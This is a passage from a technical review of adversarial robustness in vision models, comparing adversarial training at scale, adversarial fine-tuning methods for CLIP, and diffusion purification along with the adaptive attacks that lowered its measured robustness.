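Results for Swin transformers vary with the model and the test. A SwinV2 model was among the better ones in this comparison, with an attack success rate of 16.8%, but an earlier, smaller Swin was the weakest transformer that Shao and colleagues tested with AutoAttack. Tang and colleagues found that Swin transformers handle natural variation better than ViTs but are more vulnerable to computed attacks.

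Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images covered with masks. The resulting networks coped with masks of new shapes but not with masks in new colours. An attacker who knew about this training would only have to change the colours.

### What scale buys once training includes attacks

The results are different when training itself includes attacks, a method called adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how the results of adversarial training depend on its scale. They used the usual attack budget of 8/255 and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories that researchers have long used to test defences. They trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from several generators.

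Their scaling law for the loss L has the form

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows, but E′ remains however large both become. The quality of the synthetic images enters through two of the terms:

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^v and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^u

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and zero is a perfect match. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the training runs. Better images lower the floor E′, but no further than E, which it reaches when FID is zero.

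The scaling law implies that with good data, model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) should grow at roughly the same rate. It also implies that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than the larger network. Their largest run, on 500 million images, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

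That was a record at the time, though a modest advance. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defended classifiers with AutoAttack, lists the 2017 classifier of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% on the same test, a 2019 model at 59.53%, and the best model before the work of Bartoldson and colleagues, a 2023 entry, at 71.07%. Scores rose by about 15 points between 2017 and 2019, but by less than 12 over the next four years.

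Such scores are more trustworthy for adversarial training than for many other defences. An adversarially trained network has no separate cleaning step or random component for an attacker to work around, so a white-box attack on the network targets the whole defence. An attack tailored to one network could still lower its score further.

The law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited high-quality data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record model used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, matching human performance this way would still be impractical.

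### Where people fail too

To find out why the curve should level off at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set is 90.46%, which implies they were right on about 64% of the images that fooled the model. GPT-4 was right on 44.12% of those images.

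Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the original label no longer described what the image showed. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the right label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the perturbation created what looked like an object of another category, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the estimate for people was 96.46%.

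Part of the gap to 100% is a fault of the benchmark. On very small pictures, a budget of 8/255 is enough to change what the picture shows, at least when the attacker optimizes against a network that is already fairly robust. The comparison with people is weaker than the close agreement between 90% and 90.46% suggests, because it rests on three people who knew the project, and the attacks targeted the network rather than them. It still shows a real deficit in the network, which was about 17 points behind people even on the valid images.

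### Adversarial training on a billion images

CIFAR-10 is far smaller than the datasets used to train foundation models. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) brought adversarial training closer to that scale with a method called AdvXL. Its largest version trains a billion-parameter transformer on DataComp-1B, a dataset of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs from the web.

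These image-caption pairs have no category labels, so Wang and colleagues used a contrastive loss like CLIP's both to attack the image encoder and to train it. They kept a ready-made text encoder frozen. Xing and colleagues later used the same kind of loss for attack and training, with a million pairs.

Full-strength adversarial training would have taken about twenty times as much computation as AdvXL. Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting training into a long stage that used little computation per sample and a short stage that used more. In the first stage, the largest model processed 5.12 billion samples, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and attacked with two gradient steps. In the second, it trained on ImageNet with larger images and three-step attacks.

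The second stage is short but essential. In a smaller trial on ImageNet alone, a model's robust accuracy was 39.3% after the first stage and 52.5% after the second. Training at full resolution throughout gave 54.5% but took four times as much computation in the first stage.

Wang and colleagues then varied the model, the data and the length of training, and measured robust accuracy on ImageNet with 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. The table's data column lists what they used in addition to ImageNet.

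| Model | Added data | Computation (first row = 1) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 3.4 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 3.4 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
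| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (web) | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (web) | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H/14 scored 0.2 points higher than the much smaller ViT-L/16. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the gap was 2.2 points, so the larger model needed more data to be useful. More varied data also helped by itself, as ViT-L/16 gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K with the same number of training samples and computation. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered adversarial robustness. The web-scale rows differ in several ways at once, so the effect of the data cannot be separated from that of longer training.

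After a final stage at a higher resolution, the billion-parameter model classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier model had reached 78.9% and 59.6% with about a twelfth of the computation. AutoAttack still caused errors on about 15% of the images that the new model had classified correctly, compared with about 24% for the older one. These figures are not comparable with the 73.71% on CIFAR-10, where the attack budget was twice as large and there were only ten categories.

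Some of the robustness carried over to limits the model was not trained against. Training limited the change to each pixel value. An ℓ₂ limit instead bounds the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and an ℓ₁ limit bounds the sum of their absolute sizes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the model kept 70.4% accuracy at an ℓ₂ limit of 2 and 46.7% at an ℓ₁ limit of 75, both about 13 to 14 points above the previous best for models trained only against the per-pixel limit. The lower ℓ₁ accuracy still shows that the defence is much weaker when the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels.

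Neither transformers nor convolutional networks were consistently more robust in these experiments. With the same two-stage training on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, had higher accuracy under PGD than ViT-B/16 (54.2% to 52.5%). With LAION-400M added, ViT-L/16 had higher accuracy than ConvNeXt-L (62.2% to 58.5%). Transformers may make better use of large-scale adversarial training, but ViT-L/16 has about 300 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L has 198 million, which could explain some or all of the lead.

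Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation up to 5.12 billion samples. Their result shows that scale can make models considerably more robust on photographs of ordinary size, provided that training includes attacks from the start. It doesn't refute the plateau predicted for CIFAR-10, since 71.0% is well below 90% and the data and budget differ. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of AdvXL encoders inside multimodal assistants. AdvXL trains a new image encoder, which takes thousands of processor-days at the largest scale. Anyone with a product built on OpenAI's CLIP would also have to adjust every component trained to use the old encoder's vectors.

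## Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the weights OpenAI published and briefly continues training on attacked images, which avoids training a robust encoder from scratch. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned for two passes through ImageNet, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. The goal is zero-shot robustness, meaning that the encoder should also resist attacks on datasets and categories not used in fine-tuning. Other defences leave the weights unchanged and operate at inference time.

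### Three training objectives

Most later papers use TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE as baselines. All three methods adversarially train the image encoder with PGD and keep the text encoder frozen. They differ in the loss.

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in their 2022 study of zero-shot robustness. It trains the encoder to match each attacked ImageNet picture with the caption that names its category:

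L_TeCoA = −log [ exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) ],  where sₖ = cos( f(x + δ), g(tₖ) )

Here f is the image encoder, g the text encoder, tₖ the caption for category k, and y the correct category. The loss pulls an attacked photograph of a dog back towards "a photo of a dog" and away from the other 999 captions.

Schlarmann and colleagues argue that this loss has two faults. It uses only 1,000 captions, so fine-tuning can badly distort how images relate to any other text. It also depends only on the direction of the image vector, so the vector's length can change arbitrarily. Zero-shot classification ignores length, but multimodal assistants use the vectors without normalizing them, so an assistant built for the original encoder may work poorly with the fine-tuned one.

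*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two penalties. The resulting method, PMG-AFT, minimizes

L_PMG = L_TeCoA + KL( P(x + δ) ‖ P₀(x + δ) ) + KL( P(x + δ) ‖ P(x) )

P is the set of probabilities that the model being trained assigns to the captions, and P₀ is the set from the original CLIP. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they become more different. The first penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original CLIP's for the same attacked image. It is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and takes effect once the weights change. The second penalty keeps the prediction for the attacked image close to the prediction for the clean one.

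FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text. It compares the new encoder f with the original encoder f₀:

minimize over f the average over x of  max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖²

Minimizing the worst-case distance trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gave the clean image, which makes the encoder robust. Clean images also keep nearly their old vectors, in both direction and length, because the perturbation budget includes zero. An operator can therefore put the new encoder into an existing assistant without retraining the rest.

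Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small distance preserves similarity to every possible caption t:

| cos( f(x), g(t) ) − cos( f₀(x), g(t) ) | ≤ 2 ‖ f(x) − f₀(x) ‖ / max( ‖f(x)‖, ‖f₀(x)‖ )

The same inequality holds if f receives the attacked image. For example, if an attack moves the vector by 5% of its length, no caption's similarity can change by more than 0.1, so the right caption stays first if it led by more than 0.2. Leads that large are probably uncommon, because even the right caption's similarity is usually low. Training also can't guarantee a limit on how far an attack moves the vector, because PGD finds a large distance but not necessarily the largest.

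Sim-CLIP (2024) likewise works without labels. It compares the vectors of the clean and the attacked image by cosine similarity.

### Richer text for the training attacks

TeCoA computes its training attacks against short category captions. Waseda and colleagues argue that this ties the encoder too closely to ImageNet's categories, while FARE's attacks have no guidance from text at all. Their method, QT-AFT, combines FARE's distance with CLIP's contrastive loss:

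L_QT = ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖² − λ log [ exp( cos( f(x + δ), g(c) ) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos( f(x + δ), g(cⱼ) ) / τ ) ]

A multimodal assistant writes a description c of each training image. The description has at most about 50 words because CLIP's text encoder accepts little more. The sum runs over the descriptions of all images in the batch, and the weight λ is 10.

On 16 datasets outside the training set, FARE averaged 22.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adding a loss based on category captions raised this to 23.3%, and using full descriptions instead raised it to 25.8%. To find out which words matter, Waseda and colleagues removed adjectives and adverbs from the descriptions. Robust accuracy fell to 24.3%, which they take as evidence that words for colour, shape and size help. But descriptions reduced to their nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. These differences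 may be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, tested how well an attack on one caption template carries over to richer text. They perturbed images from six animal categories to reduce their similarity to "A photo of a {label}", which fell for every image. When they compared the same images with descriptions that a language model had written for each category, similarity fell for only 64.8% of the images. When they also matched the descriptions with separate crops of the image, it fell for only 28.6%, and some attacked images fitted the right descriptions better than before the attack.

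Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier methods had trained encoders on weak attacks. Their measurement only partly supports this, because it tracks an image's similarity to the correct text rather than CLIP's final answer. An image can become slightly more similar to its own description and much more similar to a wrong one. Also, an attacker who knew that a system used descriptions would target them from the start.

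Their method, SAFT, generates descriptions for each category and keeps the five whose text vectors lie closest to that of the category's name. It then attacks the average similarity

(1/5) Σₖ cos( f(x + δ), g(tₖ) )

and trains the encoder to restore it. With all vectors scaled to length 1, this average equals the dot product of the image vector with the mean of the five text vectors. SAFT thus still attacks a single point, though one that depends less on a particular phrasing.

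SAFT's gains may come more from the quality of its descriptions than from their variety. On three small-image datasets, SAFT averaged 53.2% under PGD at 1/255, compared with 46.8% for TGA-ZSR, the earlier method whose loss it builds on. SAFT reached 50.4% with one description per category, but 44.1% with three and 45.5% with ten. If variety drove the gains, accuracy would be expected to rise more steadily with the number of descriptions. Training on one template also did not leave TGA-ZSR especially weak on others. Its accuracy ranged from 43.6% to 46.8% across twelve unfamiliar templates, such as "a tattoo of the {label}", while SAFT's ranged from 50.0% to 53.4%.

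In April 2026, Xing and colleagues published AdvFLYP, which trains CLIP contrastively on attacked web images. The full version adds two penalties. One is PMG-AFT's penalty on caption probabilities, which by itself raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 34.94% to 37.40%. The other penalizes the distance from the attacked image's vector to the clean image's vector and to the original CLIP's vector. It mainly raised clean accuracy, from 54.27% to 57.50%. With both penalties, the encoder had 37.74% robust and 55.84% clean accuracy.

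Xing and colleagues credit both the loss and the web data, but their control experiments suggest that most of the improvement came from the wording of the captions. Contrastive training on ImageNet with template captions and the first penalty reached 33.33%, slightly less than PMG-AFT. With both penalties and a description of each ImageNet image written by a multimodal assistant, it reached 36.93%. Switching to web images and their original captions added less than one point. This agrees with Waseda and colleagues' results at a larger budget with a different encoder.

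More data also helped. With 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, the full method reached only 31.79% robust accuracy. Xing and colleagues expect further gains beyond a million pairs but did not test this.

### What AutoAttack leaves

All robust accuracies in the table below were measured with AutoAttack. Each group trained the listed methods itself and averaged over its own selection of datasets: 14 for Xing and colleagues, 15 for Zhang and colleagues, and 16 for Waseda and colleagues. Only rows from the same group can therefore be compared. The perturbation budget listed after each training set is the one used in fine-tuning.

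| Tested by | Method | Encoder | Training set | Attack | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | none | ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's original | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| | TeCoA | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| | PMG-AFT | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| | FARE | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 59.45 | 20.97 |
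| | AdvFLYP, full | ViT-B/32 | 1 million web pairs, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 55.84 | 37.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues | TeCoA | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 43.08 | 23.64 |
| | PMG-AFT | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 37.42 | 26.69 |
| | SAFT | ViT-B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 55.27 | 30.06 |
| Waseda and colleagues | TeCoA | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 43.3 | 21.8 |
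| | PMG-AFT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 43.1 | 23.6 |
| | FARE | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| | QT-AFT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 51.6 | 25.8 |

FARE was far less robust than TeCoA in the tests of Xing and colleagues but slightly more robust in those of Waseda and colleagues. The second result depends on one dataset, PCAM, which contains tissue images with two possible labels. FARE scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, which suggests that it gave nearly every image the same label. Without PCAM, TeCoA's average is 21.9% and FARE's is 20.7%. PCAM also reverses the ranking of FARE and QT-AFT on the larger encoder ViT-L/14, the type used in LLaVA. FARE's robust accuracy there was 25.5% and QT-AFT's was 24.7%, but without PCAM, FARE's is 23.5% and QT-AFT's is 24.3%.

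AutoAttack is a fairly strong test for these encoders, as it is for other adversarially trained networks, but none of the robust accuracies in the table was measured with an attack designed for a specific method.

The measured robustness of a defence can depend heavily on the attack, as it does for TGA-ZSR (2024). This method adds a penalty to TeCoA that keeps the encoder's attention on the image regions that the original CLIP links to the right caption. Xing and colleagues measured 37.93% accuracy under PGD at 1/255, more than for TeCoA, PMG-AFT or FARE. Under AutoAttack, which found perturbations that PGD had missed, accuracy was only 0.07%, about the same as for CLIP without a defence.

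Other tests of TGA-ZSR gave conflicting results. Waseda and colleagues measured 10.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255, less than half TeCoA's score, while Zhang and colleagues measured 28.89% at 1/255, higher than TeCoA's and PMG-AFT's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Tiny-ImageNet and the other two groups on ImageNet, which may explain some of the difference. The conflict makes SAFT's result less certain, since SAFT uses TGA-ZSR's loss. SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR shrank from 3.9 points under PGD to 1.2 under AutoAttack.

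### Attacks on parent categories

An attacker may care more about changing an image's broad category than its exact one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), computed perturbations that push an image out of its parent category, such as a zebra out of "equine". Encoders fine-tuned with TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE had poor robust accuracy on parent categories. Of the attacks described here, this one comes closest to exploiting how the earlier defences were trained. The same perturbations often changed the specific category too, and did so more often at larger budgets.

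Their own method trains on attacks against several levels of the hierarchy at once. It sums the classification losses for all levels l, from 0 for the specific category to L for the most general one, with the weights

ω_l = 1 − l / (L + 1)

so that specific categories count most. The text for a parent category is easy to write, but no single photograph shows "carnivore" in general. Dong and colleagues therefore average the vectors of images that share a parent.

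The method uses hyperbolic space, represented as a ball in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. General concepts lie near the centre and specific ones near the edge, where there is room for the many branches of a category tree. The distance between two points in the ball replaces cosine similarity in the training loss.

Under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 1/255, the method had 44.34% accuracy across 15 datasets, including ImageNet, its training dataset. TeCoA had 38.91%, and AoS, a 2025 method, had 43.88%. Combining five category trees raised the new method's accuracy to 45.39%. AoS therefore achieved most of the new method's improvement over TeCoA without using a hierarchy.

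The attack in Dong and colleagues' tests also looks rather weak. Unmodified CLIP classified 38.50% of the attacked STL10 images correctly. In Xing and colleagues' tests, which used ten PGD steps at the same budget, it classified only 11.33% correctly, although its clean accuracy was almost identical in the two studies. FARE's average accuracy under PGD was 37.93% in Dong and colleagues' tests and 21.92% in Xing and colleagues' tests. A robust accuracy of 45% in Dong and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show an improvement over 38% in Xing and colleagues' study.

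### Attacks on the text encoder

Most of these methods protect only the image encoder, leaving the text encoder vulnerable to anyone who can alter its input, such as an image search query. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) introduced LEAF, which fine-tunes the text encoder to resist small spelling changes. Like FARE, it trains the encoder to keep the vector of an altered input close to the original vector.

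Defending against text attacks seems to require separate training. When Xing and colleagues updated the text encoder during training on attacked images, robust accuracy under image attacks fell from 37.74% to 33.89%, and clean accuracy fell by two points. They suspect that training distorted the text vectors unnecessarily, since the attacks never reached that encoder.

### Robustness on unseen datasets

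Robustness learned on one image dataset carries over to others, but unevenly. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 for two encoders that Xing and colleagues tested. TeCoA was trained on ImageNet and AdvFLYP on web images.

| Dataset | TeCoA clean (%) | TeCoA attacked (%) | AdvFLYP clean (%) | AdvFLYP attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (common objects) | 91.48 | 74.86 | 92.09 | 78.50 |
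| OxfordPets (breeds of cats and dogs) | 82.01 | 59.96 | 83.89 | 59.88 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 55.79 | 25.25 | 69.48 | 37.53 |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 34.12 | 11.83 | 48.10 | 24.61 |
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft types) | 13.44 | 4.50 | 16.80 | 5.73 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 26.97 | 13.11 | 24.43 | 11.46 |

Under attack, both encoders kept over 80% of their clean accuracy on common objects but only about a third on aircraft types. On EuroSAT, which has ten categories, they scored barely above the 10% or so that a model would get by giving every image the same answer. An average over many datasets hides these weak results because a few easy datasets contribute much of the score.

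Robustness on ImageNet is a poor predictor of robustness on other datasets. When Waseda and colleagues tested models against attacks of strength 4/255, TeCoA had 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet and QT-AFT had only 19.6%, but QT-AFT was four percentage points more accurate on the unseen datasets. Xing and colleagues found that PMG-AFT classified clean ImageNet images more accurately than the original CLIP (61.74% versus 59.75%), even though it was trained on attacked images. They suspect that the model had partly memorized ImageNet.

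Adversarial fine-tuning also weakens CLIP's robustness to natural variation. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, clean accuracy fell from 33.28% to 21.47% with PMG-AFT and to 22.36% with AdvFLYP. On the unaltered photographs of ImageNet Adversarial, it fell from 29.71% to 12.32% and 13.32%, respectively. Web data hardly reduced these losses, but both encoders lost less than three points on sketches. An operator who fine-tunes CLIP to resist tiny perturbations may therefore get a system that makes more mistakes on unusual photographs, even without an attack.

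### Budgets larger than in training

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders at 1/255 and then ran AutoAttack with larger budgets. The figures are averages over the same 14 datasets.

| Method, trained at 1/255 | Attacked at 1/255 (%) | At 2/255 (%) | At 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 20.97 | 3.42 | 0.14 |
| TeCoA | 32.17 | 16.57 | 2.49 |
| PMG-AFT | 33.89 | 17.00 | 2.26 |
| AdvFLYP, full | 37.74 | 20.35 | 3.98 |

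All the methods except FARE kept about half of their robust accuracy when the perturbation budget doubled. At four times the perturbation budget used in training, none had more than 4% left. SAFT did somewhat better, with 8.65% at 4/255, but Zhang and colleagues measured this only with PGD.

The 22% to 26% that Waseda and colleagues measured at 4/255 shows that fine-tuning at that budget makes a large difference, even allowing for their different encoder and datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues found that encoders fine-tuned at 2/255 retain some robustness at 4/255, but inside assistants, only the encoders fine-tuned at 4/255 fully resisted targeted attacks of that size. An attacker who can choose the budget has little reason to stay within the one used in training, and a perturbation of 4/255 is still hard to see.

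### The cost in clean accuracy

At 1/255 the loss of clean accuracy has become fairly small. TeCoA lost 10.7 percentage points in tests by Xing and colleagues, and the full version of AdvFLYP lost 6.2. With only its penalty on image vectors, AdvFLYP lost 4.5 points and had 35.01% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues report a loss of 2.4 points, from 64.90% to 62.49%, but they measured that encoder's robust accuracy with the PGD test, which looks weak.

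Fine-tuning does not necessarily reduce CLIP's accuracy. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean image-text pairs from the web, average accuracy stayed at about 62%. The loss of accuracy in adversarial fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the attacks used in training. FARE illustrates the resulting trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, since it lost only 2.6 points of clean accuracy but was much less robust than TeCoA.

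At 4/255, the loss of clean accuracy remains large. On the 13 datasets used by both Xing and colleagues and Waseda and colleagues, unmodified ViT-B/32 averaged 65.6% on clean images and the QT-AFT encoder averaged 52.2%. QT-AFT started from ViT-B/16, which uses smaller image patches and usually classifies better than ViT-B/32, so the actual loss is probably more than 13 points. The gap was only 0.6 points on STL10 but much larger on datasets with finer distinctions between classes. On dishes, ViT-B/32 scored 83.83% and QT-AFT 44.2%, and on flowers they scored 65.62% and 30.6%.

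## Diffusion purification and denoised smoothing

Purification uses a generative model to clean an image before a classifier or encoder processes it. An operator can use the same purifier with many models without retraining them. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) suggests using one to protect large vision-language models, which are expensive to train on adversarial images. Its experiments, like most of the evidence on purification, cover only ordinary classifiers of small images.

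### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, and it can generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a pretrained diffusion model as a cleaner and named the method DiffPure. It starts by mixing the attacked image xₐ with Gaussian noise z:

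x(t) = √α(t) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t)) · z

At time t = 0, α is 1 and the image is unchanged. As t approaches 1, α falls almost to zero and only noise remains. DiffPure stops adding noise at about t = 0.1 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

It then runs the diffusion model backwards from that point to t = 0, in many small steps of the form

x ← x + ½βh · [ x + 2s(x, t) ] + √(βh) · z′

Here h is the step size, β is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and z′ is fresh noise. The network outputs s, an estimate of the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

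The noise has to be large enough to mask the perturbation. With a common noise schedule, α is about 0.9 at t = 0.1, and the noise in a typical pixel value is about five times as large as a perturbation of 8/255. Nie and colleagues prove that the forward process brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together. But too much noise also hides the object, and the diffusion model may replace it with something else.

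They also bound the distance between the cleaned image x̂ and the original x. With high probability, and assuming that s has limited size,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ γ

where δ is the attacker's perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t. The last two terms are the price of adding more noise. But the bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, as Li and colleagues point out, so it does not prove that DiffPure removes the attack.

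Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show the trade-off. When they raised the noise from 100 to 150 steps of a 1,000-step schedule, accuracy under attack rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that accuracy under attack also fell beyond 200 steps.

### From 71% to about 45%

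Nie and colleagues reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, higher than that of the adversarially trained classifiers of the time. Lee and Kim lowered the estimate by computing gradients differently and using a longer PGD attack. Kang, Song and Li (*DiffAttack*, 2023) and Li and colleagues then designed attacks that lowered it further.

The studies used two sizes of classifier, WRN-28-10 and the larger WRN-70-16. The table lists them separately because comparing the first estimate for one with a later estimate for the other would misstate the drop.

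| Tested by | Gradient through the cleaner | Attack | WRN-28-10 (%) | WRN-70-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | shortened cleaner | AutoAttack | 63.60 | 66.06 |
| Lee and Kim | shortened cleaner | PGD, 200 steps, 20 samples | 46.84 | 51.13 |
| Kang and colleagues | full gradient | DiffAttack | 46.88 | 45.31 |
| Li and colleagues | full gradient | PGD, 200 steps, 20 samples | – | 45.83 |

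All rows use the same dataset and perturbation budget, and about the same amount of noise. Li and colleagues don't name the classifier for their 45.83%, but they compare it with 71.29% and 51.13%, both for WRN-70-16.

These scores are uncertain by a few percentage points. Lee and Kim and Li and colleagues each tested 512 images, which gives a standard error of about two points. The DiffAttack scores are all multiples of 1/64, so that test may have used as few as 64 images, which would give a standard error of about six points. It is therefore unclear whether DiffAttack is stronger than a long PGD attack. Against a version of DiffPure with a slightly different sampler, the larger classifier kept 59.38% accuracy under DiffAttack, far more than it kept under Li and colleagues' PGD attack on a similar version.

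The drop of about 25 points from the first estimate is much larger than any of these errors. It also reverses the comparison with adversarial training, whose best CIFAR-10 score at this budget is 73.71%.

### What was wrong with the first attacks

The early evaluations suffered from gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients misleading or useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Gradient-based attacks then fail, so the model looks robust even though a better search would find those examples.

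One early attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy against it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers a plausible reason for this result. BPDA's approximation suits blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little, but a diffusion model makes large structured changes even to clean images.

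Computing an exact gradient takes a lot of computation because the diffusion network runs about 100 times for each image. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every run, which can exceed a processor's memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate in practice.

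Lee and Kim tested how much the choice of gradient matters by changing only the gradient method in a PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% when they backpropagated directly through a purification process with fewer steps. Using fewer steps gives only an approximate gradient, but it was evidently far more useful to the attack.

Kang and colleagues computed the full gradient in segments. They stored only the images between steps, then rebuilt the calculation for one step at a time, so memory use hardly grew with the number of steps. They also added a term to the attacker's loss:

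L = L_class + λ · average over t of w(t) · d( x(t), x′(t) )

Here x(t) is the image at time t as noise is added, x′(t) is the image at the same time as noise is removed, d is a distance, and w(t) and λ are weights. Maximizing this term pushes x′(t) away from x(t) at many intermediate times. The attack then depends less on the classifier's gradient, which has to pass back through thousands of layers.

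Because DiffPure draws new noise for every image, an attack can fail even with exact gradients if it averages too few of them. An earlier attack with full gradients left robust accuracy at 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attribute to too few steps or random samples. They used 200 PGD steps and averaged 20 gradients at each. Doubling the samples gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so more computation of the same kind no longer helped.

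In Lee and Kim's comparison, AutoAttack, usually the stricter test, was weaker than PGD with averaged gradients. The smaller classifier's accuracy was almost 17 points lower under PGD than under AutoAttack. A high AutoAttack score for a randomized defence is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Purification has probably received less scrutiny because these attacks take so much computation. Li and colleagues' attack on the original DiffPure runs the diffusion network 400,000 times per image. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on diffusion purification that processed about 16 images a day on an A100 AI processor. But a defender cannot rely on attacks being slow. With a deterministic sampler, DiffPure had 41.21% robust accuracy with 100 reverse steps and 41.41% with one, so the extra steps slowed both the attack and the defence without adding robustness.

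### What purification still offers

Purification appears to work very well against attackers who do not know it is being used. Li and colleagues tested it on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with three query attacks and one transfer attack at 8/255. DiffPure averaged 92.20% accuracy, compared with 81.38% for the best adversarially trained classifier. When Lee and Kim ran their adaptive attack on the same dataset with the same 8/255 budget and classifier design, DiffPure's accuracy was only 34.30%, compared with 60.90% for the best adversarially trained classifier under AutoAttack.

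The transfer attack in the first test used adversarial images computed on a surrogate classifier without a purifier. An attacker who suspects purification could put a public diffusion model in front of the surrogate, and the 92% figure is weak evidence of how the defense would perform in that case.

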